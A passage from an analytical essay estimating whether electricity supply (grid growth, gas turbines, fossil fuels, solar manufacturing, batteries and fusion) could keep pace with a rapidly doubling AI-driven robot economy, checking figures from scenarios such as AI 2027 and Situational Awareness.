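The American series leaves out most of the electricity that factories generated for themselves before 1989, so growth in the 1980s was somewhat slower than the table suggests. Generation hardly changed between 2005 and 2020. It is rising again, but the EIA expects growth to slow to 1.2% in 2027, partly because it forecasts a milder summer.

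In absolute terms, US generation rises more in 2026 than in the average year of any earlier decade. The increase is 114 TWh, compared with 78 TWh a year in the 1960s. Matching the 1960s growth rate today would require adding more than 300 TWh a year, and the equipment would have to come from an industry that has spent decades supplying a flat market.

Most forecasts imply that AI will not require US electricity generation to grow as fast through 2030 as it did in the 1960s. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, collected projections in which yearly American demand rises by 449 to 855 TWh through 2030. This is growth of 2% to 3.6% a year over five years, at most about half the 1960s rate. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster alone would require growth of about 4.5% a year from 2026 to 2030. Only his figure for all AI, if the United States hosted all of it, would require faster growth than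 in any decade in the table. American generation would then have to double in about four years.

China is currently expanding its electricity supply the fastest. According to Anthropic, it connected more than 400 GW of new capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen gigawatts in the United States. Its total capacity was then about 3,350 GW and had grown by a seventh in a year, a rate that would double it in about five years. Generation rose more slowly, by about 630 TWh, because most of the new capacity was solar and wind, which have low capacity factors, and many older coal plants ran for fewer hours. That increase was still more than five times the American increase in 2026.

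### Why new supply takes so long

Before allowing a power plant to connect to the grid, a US grid operator studies whether nearby lines can carry the plant's output, and projects queue for these studies. CSIS puts the median wait at more than five years in 2023, and Anthropic gives four to six years. If the lines are too weak, new ones are needed. New transmission lines since 2005 have taken more than ten years on average, largely because state commissions have to approve them and long lines cross several states.

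Electrical equipment is also in short supply. Transformers change the voltage between power plants, long-distance lines and customers, and circuit breakers cut the current when something fails. American manufacturers need about three years to deliver either. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centres, describes utilities that agree to supply a data centre with, for example, 500 MW in 2027, then move the date to 2029 because they can't get the transformers and breakers. Utilities also increasingly want customers to post large deposits or commit to paying for the power even if they don't use it.

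*Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains why manufacturers of transformers and switchgear hesitate to build more factories despite higher demand. At the usual profit margins, a new factory pays off only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years, and these companies suffered when earlier booms ended. Their caution makes sense in an economy that may stop growing, but if the economy doubled every year, demand would outgrow a new factory within months. The planner of a robot economy would therefore have little reason to hold back.

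Demand forecasts have also risen faster than anyone can build new supply. Forecasts of five-year growth in US peak demand went from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025, according to *The Great Power Up*, an overview by the law firm Foley. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, buys capacity in advance through auctions. EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026) reports that the auction for 2028/29 fell 6,831 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable supply.

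Developers can finish a data centre in about two years, so many would rather build their own power plants than wait for a grid connection. CSIS, in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, calls getting power quickly the central principle behind data-centre investment. Most of these private plants burn gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of them to power data centres by 2030, mainly in the United States, and about a fifth of the American projects have begun clearing land or building. A plant without a grid connection needs spare capacity to handle breakdowns and rapid swings in the data centre's load, so its owner must install 30–70% more capacity than the data centre needs. A shortage of gas turbines could cancel out the time saved.

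Companies can also spread their computing over several places. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, has said that some sites could easily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would take some work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes training one model at many smaller sites, each near a plant with a few hundred spare megawatts. This helps with local bottlenecks but doesn't reduce the total power needed or remove local opposition. Epoch AI reports that such opposition has already led Lordstown, Ohio, to ban further data centres near one of OpenAI's Stargate sites.

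Much of the American delay is therefore procedural. China issues construction permits in three to six months, and the special economic zones in *AI 2027* waive most rules, so the zones could probably build at the Chinese pace from the start. They would still need transformers, breakers and cables, so they could probably build faster than that only once robots had expanded the factories that make this equipment.

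### Electricity in the reference case

The first twelve million machines of the reference case need 105 TWh a year, which is 2.3% of US generation in 2026 and 0.4% of world consumption in 2024. The world total, about 27,700 TWh, is calculated from the 415 TWh that data centres used that year and their 1.5% share of consumption, as given in IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

An extra 105 TWh of demand in a single year would use up nearly all of the growth in US generation in 2026, and it is almost twice the 56 TWh of growth that the EIA expects for 2027. Such an increase is not unprecedented, however. AI servers worldwide need about 80 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, not counting cooling, and the power industry is supplying it with some strain.

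If the yearly addition doubles each year and no machines wear out, the total consumption of machines built since the end of 2028 grows as follows.

| End of | Consumption of all machines (TWh per year) | Compared with US generation in 2026 | Compared with world consumption in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 152 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 2030 | 455 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 2031 | 1,060 | 23% | 4% |
| 2032 | 2,270 | 50% | 8% |
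| 2033 | 4,700 | 104% | 17% |
| 2035 | 19,300 | 424% | 70% |

Through 2030, the machines would use less electricity than data centres. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh that year, twice as much as the machines, which would not pass that level until late 2031.

The first zones are in the United States and China, which together generate about 14,600 TWh a year. If all other demand there stayed flat, the machines would require generation in the two countries to grow by 4% in 2031, 8% in 2032 and 14% in 2033. China's generation grew by an average of 12% a year in the 2000s, so there is a precedent for the growth rates through 2032, but not for the amounts of electricity added. The machines built in 2032 would need 1,200 TWh a year, while the latest yearly increases in the two countries total about 745 TWh. At today's pace of construction, demand from the machines would start to exceed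 supply during 2032, or earlier if data centres took a large part of the new power.

Spreading the machines over the whole world would delay this by about a year. By 2035, world generation would have to grow by 26% a year, doubling every three years and growing twice as fast as in China's best decade. In Binder's model, robots build the power plants, and American utilities double in roughly four to five years after full automation. If that began at the end of 2028, the United States would gain about 4,500 TWh by 2033, close to what all the machines in the reference case would consume at that date. Factories, mines and smelters would compete for the same power.

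## Natural gas, turbines and the other fossil fuels

A robot economy that needed power quickly would probably start by burning gas, as data-centre developers do when they can't wait for the grid. Gas plants run day and night, need little land and take about two years to build. The number a country can run depends on the gas in the ground, the wells and pipelines that deliver it, and the supply of turbines. In late 2026 the United States has plenty of gas, but turbines are scarce.

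### Shale gas for a 100 GW cluster

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that American shale gas could power even his 100 GW cluster. He estimates that the Marcellus and Utica shales, around Pennsylvania, produce about 36 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That could generate just under 150 GW with simple generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's hot exhaust to drive a second turbine with steam. He estimates that the cluster would need about 1,200 new wells. A rig drills roughly three wells a month, so the 40 rigs then working in the Marcellus could drill them in ten months.

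The heat rate of a power plant, meaning the fuel energy it burns per kilowatt-hour, allows a check. A good combined-cycle plant burns about 6,500 British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, and a cubic foot of gas contains about 1,037 Btu. Running 100 GW for a day produces 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours, which requires

2.4 billion × 6,500 / 1,037 ≈ 15 Bcf of gas a day

Simple generators, at about 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, would need 23 Bcf a day. The United States produces roughly 110 Bcf a day, so the cluster would take 14% of national output in the first case and 21% with simple generators.

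Aschenbrenner's well count is somewhat low. He assumes that each new well produces 0.01 Bcf a day, so 1,200 wells would produce 12 Bcf a day, but the cluster needs 15 to 23. His estimate of the drilling needed to maintain production is much further off. Shale wells lose most of their flow within a few years, and he estimates that two new wells a month, each yielding 20 Bcf over its lifetime, would replace the gas the cluster burned. But the cluster would burn about 460 Bcf a month, the lifetime output of 23 such wells. If each well yielded 8 Bcf, which is closer to the Marcellus average, replacing the gas would take 57 wells a month, or 19 rigs working permanently instead of one.

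The argument still holds after these corrections, since 19 rigs is only half the number he counted in the Marcellus. Drilling has also become more productive. Slides from the consultancy BCG (2025) show American gas output rising since 2019 while the number of gas rigs fell by about a third. Berman (2024), in *Draining America First*, was more sceptical, because Marcellus output had apparently stopped growing at about 26 Bcf a day although companies kept adding wells. Either depletion or a lack of pipelines would explain that.

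Several companies want to build such pipelines. The proposed Borealis line could carry up to 2 Bcf a day from Appalachia as far as the Louisiana coast, according to the American Oil & Gas Reporter. That much gas would feed about 13 GW of combined-cycle plants, so a 100 GW cluster far from the wells would need seven or eight lines of that size. Building the cluster near the wells is easier. East of Pittsburgh, developers are converting the Homer City coal plant to gas to supply up to 4.5 GW to a data-centre campus. Fortune (2025) reports that it will be the largest gas plant in the country. A 100 GW cluster would need 22 plants of that size.

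Other buyers want the gas too. Berman cites a forecast in which American net exports grow from 13 to 29 Bcf a day by 2035, an increase about as large as the cluster's whole demand. According to JPT's *How AI's Power Appetite Is Opening a New Market for Natural Gas*, data centres could add up to 6 Bcf a day to demand by 2030, enough to fuel 40 GW of combined-cycle plants.

### Turbine factories and their order books

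Aschenbrenner expected the generators to be harder to secure than the gas, but thought about $100 billion would pay for 100 GW of plants. Money has since stopped being the main obstacle. The world's factories can make about 67 GW of gas turbines a year, judging by BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which forecasts that announced expansions will add 35 GW and bring the total to 102 GW by 2030. Three companies hold about two thirds of current capacity. The table draws mainly on Jaffe (2026), *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*. The figure for Mitsubishi's yearly output is the three companies' combined capacity minus that of the other two.

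| Maker | Output per year | Backlog, mid-2026 | Expansion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW | 116 GW, including reservations | 30 GW a year by 2030, if orders hold up |
| Siemens Energy | 15–16 GW | 69 GW | Capacity for 15 more medium-sized turbines |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | About 9 GW | 32–35 GW | Twice the 2024 level |

The combined backlogs equal about five years of production. Siemens Energy's customers wait about three years. Mitsubishi is signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). GE Vernova has sold more than half of what it can deliver in 2031.

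Gas turbine orders have grown as fast as the whole economy does in the scenarios. GE Vernova's contracts and reservations rose from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and reached 116 GW by mid-2026, doubling in about eleven months. The company expects at least 125 GW by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026), which would be a much slower rise. Factories have not kept pace with orders. An increase from 67 to 102 GW in four years is growth of 11% a year, a doubling time of more than six and a half years.

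Existing demand would use up that expansion even without robots. A Mitsubishi executive told S&P Global that customers now want more than 100 GW a year, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. S&P Global also reports that Siemens Energy puts the market at 70 to 80 GW, excluding most data-centre demand.

American power companies completed more than 150 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2003, with a peak of over 55 GW in 2002. At the average pace of those four years, the cluster's 100 GW would take about two and a half years. S&P Global counts 51 GW of American orders for heavy-duty turbines in 2025, a level last seen in that boom. Orders had averaged under 10 GW a year over the two decades before. But S&P Global expects only 85 GW of gas projects to start operating by 2030, a yearly pace about half that of the early 2000s.

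That boom ended badly for manufacturers, and BloombergNEF warns that weaker AI demand or cheap batteries could leave factories underused again. It also finds that final assembly is no longer the slowest stage. Manufacturers worry more about large forgings, special alloys, generators, skilled workers and single-crystal blades, which foundries cast as one crystal of metal so they keep their shape in very hot gas. A robot economy would therefore have to expand foundries and forges as well as turbine plants.

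The machines in the reference case need about 35 GW of additional power in 2030, 69 GW in 2031 and 138 GW in 2032. Even if every gas turbine in the world went to these machines, the turbine factories planned for 2030 could not meet their demand by some point in 2032. Adding steam turbines to make combined-cycle plants would raise the gas turbines' output by about half and delay the shortage by about seven months.

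### Engines, jet turbines and fuel cells

Developers who can't get a large turbine are buying other gas-powered equipment. SemiAnalysis lists 800 MW of American data-centre contracts for Wärtsilä, whose engines also power cruise ships. It also lists a 1.2 GW turbine order that the data-centre builder Crusoe placed with Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner. The Korean firm Doosan Enerbility, a newer maker of large turbines, has sold 1.9 GW to Elon Musk's xAI. These orders total 3.9 GW, less than Homer City.

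Some of the substitutes are also running short. Aeroderivative turbines, which adapt jet engines to generate electricity, compete with aircraft and weapons for the same parts, and BloombergNEF expects capacity to make them to grow only 39% by 2030. Foley reports that piston engines are also scarce. Fuel cells, which convert gas to electricity chemically, without burning it, need no turbine parts, but production is small. Bloom Energy, the leading supplier, said in 2025 that it would double its capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026.

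A robot economy could generate power with car engines, a cruder option than turbines. Carmakers still build more than 60 million engines a year, and at 50 kW each, one year's production could generate 3,000 GW. The engines would wear out after perhaps 5,000 hours, about seven months of continuous use, and would burn far more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. Factories would also have to build generators for them. Still, the size of the car industry suggests that the turbine shortage limits efficient gas power much more than gas power overall. If engines replaced turbines on a large scale, wells and pipelines would become the limit sooner.

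### How much fuel is left

The amount of gas in the ground hardly limits a few years of growth. If combined-cycle plants powered all the machines in the reference case, they would burn 4.7 trillion cubic metres of gas by the end of 2035, well under 1% of what the world can still recover. Building the economy around the machines takes much more fuel, which Binder estimates in an appendix to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

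| Fuel | Extracted by 2024 | Still recoverable | Share used | Used to build today's capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 51% | 500 |
| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 16% | 38 |
| Coal (billion tonnes) | 400 | Over 10,000 | Under 4% | 130 |

The last column separates the energy embodied in buildings and machines from the fuel burned for driving, heating and running what people already had. Investment has averaged about 25% of world output, and Binder assumes the industries that supply it are 1.5 to 2 times as energy-intensive as the average. Multiplying these puts investment's share of all fuel at 38–50%. He uses about a third for oil and coal, and a quarter for gas because so much of it heats homes. Using shares below 38–50% makes sense if some of what the fuel built has since been scrapped.

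A second capital stock as large as today's would then take another 500 billion barrels of oil. Including what the economy burned in the meantime, Binder puts the total at 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, which the remaining oil could supply at rising cost. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than the 1,500 billion left. Gas would last longer. A fivefold economy would bring the share of gas used to 48%, about where oil is now, and a tenfold one to 88%, so geology starts to limit growth at about eight to ten times today's size. He finds no geological limit for coal at any plausible size, although mines would have to go deeper. Coal from underground mines in Appalachia already costs more than five times as much as coal from the surface mines of Wyoming and Montana.

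The result for oil depends heavily on how much past oil went into building today's capital and how much into running it. If only a sixth had gone into building it, an economy five times as large would need about 1,000 billion barrels for construction, and the remaining oil might just be enough. The method also assumes that new factories take as much fuel to build as old ones did, and in the same mix of fuels. One reader pointed out that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, though they would have to do so on a far larger scale. Binder agreed that substitutes exist and said his limit applies only to present production methods.

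Binder seems to allow too much oil for running the economy during very fast growth. He adds 200 to 500 billion barrels for the first doubling, which equals 5 to 14 years of present oil output, but an economy that doubles in a year burns fuel for only one year. With a smaller allowance, the remaining oil would support an economy nearly four times today's size, or just under two doublings.

The number of wells would limit growth before the total amount of oil did. Duplicating today's capital stock in one year would take 14 times the world's yearly oil output and about nine times its yearly gas output. A robot economy a tenth the size of today's would need 50 billion barrels of oil to double in a year, more than the 36.5 billion that all the world's wells produce in that time. It would have to multiply the number of wells, or switch to other energy, long before it matched the present economy.

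### Carbon dioxide and the end of a fossil-fuelled boom

Running machines on gas would do modest climate damage at first. A combined-cycle plant emits about 0.35 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a 100 GW cluster would emit roughly 300 million tonnes a year, just under 1% of the world's fossil emissions. The reference case would emit about 9 billion tonnes in total by the end of 2035, equal to three months of world emissions at the present rate. Methane leaks from wells and pipelines would add to the warming.

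Construction would emit far more. Burning the oil, gas and coal in the last column of the table would release about 570 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 15 years of current emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates warming of about 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, so building a second capital stock this way would warm the planet by about a quarter of a degree. Each further doubling would emit twice as much as the one before. Three doublings would together emit 4 trillion tonnes and add about 1.8 °C to the warming so far, and more if coal replaced oil as the oil ran out.

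If a robot economy as large as today's world economy doubled every year, it would exhaust the recoverable oil in about two years and the gas in a little over three. If coal then had to replace both, even 10,000 billion tonnes would last only four or five doublings in all. Burning that much coal would release more than ten times as much carbon dioxide as fossil fuels have emitted to date. Binder expects the climate to force a switch away from fossil fuels before coal runs out, which would slow growth.

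## Solar manufacturing and how fast it has grown

An economy without fossil fuels would probably run mostly on sunlight. Companies already mass-produce solar panels, and no other source of energy has grown so fast for so long. The world installed about 0.3 GW of panels in 2000 and nearly 700 GW in 2025, so yearly installations doubled every 2.2 years on average. That is slower than the reference case, which doubles every year.

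### Installations since 2000

The figures from 2010 on come from IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), the yearly count by a solar research programme of the International Energy Agency. The figures for 2000 and 2005 come from the European Photovoltaic Industry Association.

| Period | Yearly installations, start to end (GW) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 36% | 2.2 years |
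| 2005–2010 | 1.4 to 17 | 65% | 1.4 years |
| 2010–2015 | 17 to 51 | 25% | 3.2 years |
| 2015–2020 | 51 to 146 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2020–2023 | 146 to 465 | 47% | 1.8 years |
| 2023–2025 | 465 to 698 | 23% | 3.4 years |

Solar installations have grown in bursts, rising by about 90% in both 2011 and 2023, close to the pace of the reference case. Installations fell slightly after the first burst. After the second, growth slowed to 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025.

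Factory output levelled off sooner. Companies shipped 703 GW of panels in 2024 and 706 GW in 2025, according to ITRPV (2026), a technology survey by solar manufacturers and research institutes.

Other counts for 2025 are lower, including the IEA's own figure of 605 GW, reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Part of the gap arises because China reports many of its solar farms by inverter capacity. Inverters turn the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current, and developers of large farms usually install 1.1 to 1.5 times as much panel capacity as their inverters can handle. IEA PVPS adds 65 GW to the Chinese total to correct for this.

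### Why installations are falling in 2026

China installed 110.83 GW of solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than in the same period of 2025, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). China accounted for about 60% of world installations in 2025, so the world total will almost certainly fall too.

Forecasters expected a smaller fall in solar installations. In December 2025, BloombergNEF projected that the world would install 649 GW in 2026, slightly less than in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* later forecast 612 GW, with installations in China down 24%. If China installs as much in the last quarter as it did a year earlier, its total for 2026 will be down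 about 41%. The world would then install roughly 560 GW, a fifth less than in 2025, even if installations in all other countries together grew by 10%. That is within the Chinese industry association's range of 500 to 667 GW, reported in TaiyangNews' *CPIA*.

The main cause of the fall is a change in Chinese policy. Until June 2025, new solar farms in China could sell electricity at guaranteed prices, but now they must sell at market prices. Developers rushed to finish projects before the deadline, which makes the later fall look steeper. Market prices are also low when solar farms produce most, because their output all peaks around midday. Sometimes prices turn negative, or the grid operator orders farms to cut output because the lines can't carry it. IEA PVPS finds that in a growing number of countries, permits, grid connections and these output cuts now hold back solar more than panel costs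 do.

Solar panels are cheap and plentiful. Their price in China has fallen by more than 60% since early 2023, and manufacturers have lost nearly $5 billion since early 2024. Demand is therefore limiting installations in 2026, and factories could supply many more panels.

### From quartz to finished panel

Nearly all solar panels, or modules, use crystalline silicon. Furnaces reduce quartz to impure silicon, which chemical plants turn into a gas and then deposit as very pure polysilicon. The next plant melts the polysilicon and slowly pulls out a single large crystal, called an ingot, which diamond-coated wires slice into wafers. Each cut turns 49 micrometres of silicon into dust. Cell factories then treat the wafers so that light drives a current through them, and print metal contacts on both sides. Module factories connect the cells and seal them behind glass.

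The plants at the start of the solar supply chain take longest to build. Polysilicon plants are large chemical works that use a lot of electricity, and they take roughly one and a half to three years. Wafer and cell factories usually take one to two years. A module factory is mainly a hall with assembly lines and can open in under a year.

Casey Handmer, a physicist who founded the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, argued for faster solar growth to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *China is killing the US on energy*. He thinks the United States could build the whole solar manufacturing chain in two years or less. If factories took two years to build, an industry that doubled every year would need three times as much factory capacity under construction as in operation.

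The industry already has far more capacity than it uses. By the end of 2025, the world's factories could make about 1,460 GW of modules a year, 1,260 GW of cells and 1,230 GW of polysilicon and wafers, but companies shipped only 706 GW. Manufacturers expanded during the boom that ended in 2023, and demand then grew more slowly than they had planned for. Some of the idle lines were probably built to make PERC, an older type of cell that accounted for only about 15% of shipments in 2025.

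Every panel needs every manufacturing stage, so the stage with the least capacity limits output to at most 1,230 GW a year, 74% more than in 2025. IEA PVPS estimates that a market of 1,000 GW a year would put present capacity to use, which suggests a lower practical limit. If demand doubled every year, it would use up the idle capacity in six to ten months.

Very little of this capacity is in the United States. American factories can make only 3.2 GW of cells a year, according to an industry estimate in Kaizuka (2026). At that rate, they would need 15 years to make the 48 GW of panels for the first twelve million machines of the reference case. An American zone would therefore have to import panels or build its own factories first.

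### The learning rate

The learning rate is the percentage by which a product's price falls each time the total amount ever made doubles. ITRPV puts it at 26% for solar panels between 1976 and 2025. With *p* for the price and *Q* for cumulative shipments, this means

p = p₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.43

At the end of 2025, cumulative shipments of solar panels were 3,178 GW, and panels cost 9 cents per watt. Doubling the cumulative total would bring the price to 6.7 cents, and three doublings would bring it to 3.6 cents. At the present rate of shipments, the first doubling would take four and a half years. If yearly shipments doubled every year, all three doublings would take a little over four years.

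Handmer gives a much higher learning rate of 43%, which would cut the price to 1.7 cents after three doublings. His figure equals the exponent *b* in the formula, so he may have mistaken the exponent for the learning rate.

Past prices are also an imperfect guide to costs. When manufacturers sell at a loss, as many have recently, prices fall even if production hasn't improved. And panels are now a small part of the cost of a solar farm. In the interview with Patel, the two men put the panels at about 8 cents per watt and the whole installation at around a dollar. At those prices, halving the price of panels would lower the total by only 4%.

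For a robot economy, the learning rate matters mainly because it indicates how much material and machine time each panel takes. At a learning rate of 26%, costs halve after 2.3 doublings of cumulative output, which is near the fast end of the range Davidson and Hadshar found for energy industries.

### Panels for the reference case

IEA PVPS estimates that the 2,974 GW installed by the end of 2025 could generate 3,378 TWh a year, a capacity factor of 13%. Many of these panels are on roofs or in cloudy countries. Panels that track the sun at a sunny site can reach about 25%.

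The 706 GW shipped in 2025 would deliver an average of 92 GW at the world's present capacity factor, or 177 GW at sunny sites. The reference case's first twelve million machines need 12 GW, which would take 13% of a year's shipments at the present capacity factor, or 7% at sunny sites.

The table compares the panels the machines would need at sunny sites with projected total shipments. The projection starts at an assumed 560 GW in 2026 and doubles every 3.2 years, as installations did between 2010 and 2020.

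| Year | Extra average power for new machines (GW) | Panels needed (GW) | Projected world shipments (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 17 | 69 | 1,070 |
| 2030 | 35 | 139 | 1,320 |
| 2031 | 69 | 277 | 1,640 |
| 2032 | 138 | 554 | 2,040 |
| 2033 | 277 | 1,110 | 2,530 |
| 2034 | 554 | 2,220 | 3,130 |
| 2035 | 1,110 | 4,430 | 3,890 |

Solar could power the machines until 2035 without growing any faster than it did in the 2010s, provided that the machines got nearly all the panels in the last years before 2035. Today's factories could supply enough panels until the end of 2033 if they ran at their full output of 1,230 GW a year and had no other customers. If other customers kept buying 706 GW a year, the factories would fall short during 2032. At full output, they would add about 300 GW of average power a year, three times as much as the gas turbine factories planned for 2030.

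If the whole robot economy, including its factories and mines, used ten times as much power as the machines alone, demand would overtake the projected shipments in 2030 instead of 2035.

### Covering the prairies

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, solar panels spread over prairies and icecaps during about three months of 2030. How much power they would produce depends on how closely they are spaced. Solar farms with tracking panels take up roughly four acres per megawatt today, because the rows need gaps so that they don't shade each other. At a capacity factor of 25%, they average about 15 watts per square metre of ground. Binder's thin film, which lies flat with no gaps, would deliver 40 watts per square metre.

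Handmer assumes one acre per megawatt and the same 25% capacity factor, which would give an average of 62 watts per square metre. This is too optimistic. A good modern panel produces about 235 watts per square metre in full sun, so a megawatt of panels would cover slightly more than an acre even with no gaps between them. Without gaps, the panels would have no room to turn and follow the sun, so they could not reach a 25% capacity factor.

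| Average power | Panels at 25% | Years of 2025 shipments | Land with today's spacing | Land covered by Binder's film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 4 TW | 6 | 67,000 km² | 25,000 km² |
| 3 TW | 12 TW | 17 | 200,000 km² | 75,000 km² |
| 18 TW (present world energy use) | 72 TW | 102 | 1.2 million km² | 450,000 km² |

Generating an average of three terawatts with solar panels would require an area the size of Nebraska, about 7% of North America's Great Plains, and nearly four times as many panels as companies have ever shipped.

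There is plenty of land, but making the panels quickly enough would be very hard. To install 12 TW in three months, factories would have to produce panels 68 times as fast as in 2025. If output were still at its 2025 level when the zones opened at the end of 2028, it would have to double every two and a half months to reach that pace by early 2030. In the reference case, all the machines draw only 52 GW at the end of 2030, which solar farms on about a thousandth of the Great Plains could supply. A prairie full of panels by then is therefore far more consistent with machines doubling every few months than every year. Icecaps would be a poor place for panels because the polar night lasts for months.

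### Silver, glass and batteries

Silver is the scarcest material in today's panels. Manufacturers print it in thin lines on each cell to collect the current. ITRPV estimates that the panels shipped in 2025 contained 7,244 tonnes of silver, 21% of the world's supply, although the silver industry's survey gives 17%. At the same amount of silver per watt, the entire supply would be enough for about 3,300 GW of panels a year. The reference case would need more panels than that in 2035.

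Manufacturers used significantly less silver in 2025 than in 2024 for about the same number of panels. They expect the most common type of cell to need 6.3 milligrams per watt within ten years, down from about 10, and the world's entire annual silver supply would then be enough for 5,400 GW of panels. Some makers of other types of cell already replace part of the silver with copper. Manufacturers have a strong reason to go further, because the price of silver more than doubled between June 2025 and June 2026. By then, the silver in a panel cost about 2.5 cents per watt, more than a quarter of the panel's price. Silver therefore seems much easier to replace than the inputs in the slow-growth argument, and a shortage would probably raise the cost of panels for a while without stopping production.

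Glass is heavier but made from common materials, mainly sand, soda ash and limestone. Two sheets of 2 mm glass weigh 10 kg per square metre, or about 43,000 tonnes per gigawatt of panels. The panels shipped in 2025 would contain 30 million tonnes if they all had two sheets, and 12 TW of panels would contain about 510 million tonnes. The difficulty would be building enough furnaces, which run continuously for years and are expensive to restart if they cool.

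Batteries would run short sooner than glass. According to the IEA figures in TaiyangNews' *IEA*, the world added 108 GW of battery storage in 2025, about 40% more than the year before. Grid batteries typically deliver full power for two to three hours, so the batteries added that year could store roughly 270 GWh. The first 12 GW of machines would need 144 GWh to run for twelve hours without sun. If battery output kept growing by 40% a year, the new machines in the reference case would need more than the world's entire output in 2034.

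Handmer sets a higher standard for data centres. To keep one running 99.99% of the time, he allows 24 hours of storage and 10 MW of panels for each megawatt of steady demand. By that standard, the first 12 GW would take 120 GW of panels and 288 GWh of batteries, slightly more than the world added to its grids in 2025. Robots could tolerate more interruptions. Car battery factories, which already make around 1,000 GWh a year, could also supply solar farms. Stopping work at night would remove the need for most of the batteries but slow growth by leaving machines idle.

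### How much faster solar could grow

Handmer expects solar manufacturing to grow much faster once someone wants electricity badly enough. He told Patel that a buyer with an unlimited budget could ask suppliers to make their factories ten times as large. If they managed it in the two years he allows for building a whole supply chain, output would double about every seven months. He cites Henry Kaiser, whose wartime shipyards ran short of steel until he built his own steel mill and opened his own mine. Solar panels are simpler than turbines, and AI companies can pay almost any price for electricity because chips cost them so much more.

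He thinks regulation is the main obstacle in the United States, where an environmental review for a solar farm can take four years. He would avoid the grid by putting data centres, panels and batteries together on private land in Texas. An AI directing construction in a zone without such rules could do this from the start.

His forecasts have not done well so far. He said in 2025 that solar growth was accelerating, but shipments were flat that year and installations are falling in 2026. He also expected most data centres that break ground in 2027 to run mainly on solar power, but most private power plants for data centres still burn gas.

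The 2026 slump nevertheless supports part of his argument. Factories are half idle because their customers can't connect solar farms to the grid or earn enough from them at midday. Neither problem would stop a robot economy that built its own batteries and used all the power itself.

Solar's growth has depended partly on subsidies. Guaranteed prices created most of the early demand, first in Germany and Japan and later in China, and Chinese installations collapsed soon after the government withdrew them. Bernreuter Research's *Solar demand in China slightly recovers after slump in spring* cautions against reading too much into the collapse, because the rush to install before the deadline distorts comparisons with 2025. Compared with the same quarters two years earlier, the decline became smaller each quarter until early 2026. Cheap panels also sell in countries that offer little subsidy.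 IEA PVPS estimates that Pakistan installed about 16 GW in 2025, almost all of it in small local systems.

A stronger objection is that the growth started from a small base. Yicai Global's *China's Solar Power Capacity Soars 40,000-Fold in 16 Years* (2026) reports that China's solar capacity grew 40,000-fold between 2009 and 2025. That is about 15 doublings in 16 years, nearly the pace of the reference case, but capacity started at about 30 MW, the size of one modest solar farm today. By October 2026, it was growing by 16% a year, a doubling time of 4.6 years, according to *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026).

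The reference case would eventually need panel output to double every year from a base of thousands of gigawatts. The closest precedent is the boom of 2020 to 2023, when installations doubled every 1.8 years from a base of 146 GW. Human workers built the factories for that boom, so robots might expand production faster, but no energy industry has doubled every year at that scale.

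## Fusion by 2029 compared with actual fusion programmes

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, fusion power is commonplace in 2029, though no fusion machine has ever delivered electricity to a grid. Solar manufacturers already produce about 700 GW of panels a year, but a fusion industry would have to start from nothing. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, which leaves at most 20 months before the end of 2029. Almost a million AI researchers then work at 40 times human speed, and by May they have made decades of design progress. Whether 2029 is plausible depends on how much of the remaining work on fusion is design.

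### From a hot plasma to a power plant

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. Most programmes use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more easily than other fuels. Even these need temperatures above 100 million degrees Celsius, at which the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. A tokamak holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Other machines compress the fuel for a tiny fraction of a second with lasers or magnetic pulses.

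Physicists measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the fusion energy divided by the heating energy that enters the plasma. A power plant needs a gain well above one, because heaters waste electricity and turbines waste heat. If heaters get a fraction *h* of their electricity into the plasma, and turbines turn a fraction *t* of the plant's heat into electricity, the net electricity per unit of fusion energy is

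t × (1 + 1/Q) − 1 / (h × Q)

The table assumes 40% for both fractions. It leaves out the pumps and the refrigerators for the magnets, which would take a further share.

| Gain (Q) | Net electricity from 100 MW of fusion power |
|---|---|
| 1 | −170 MW |
| 5 | −2 MW |
| 10 | 19 MW |
| 25 | 32 MW |

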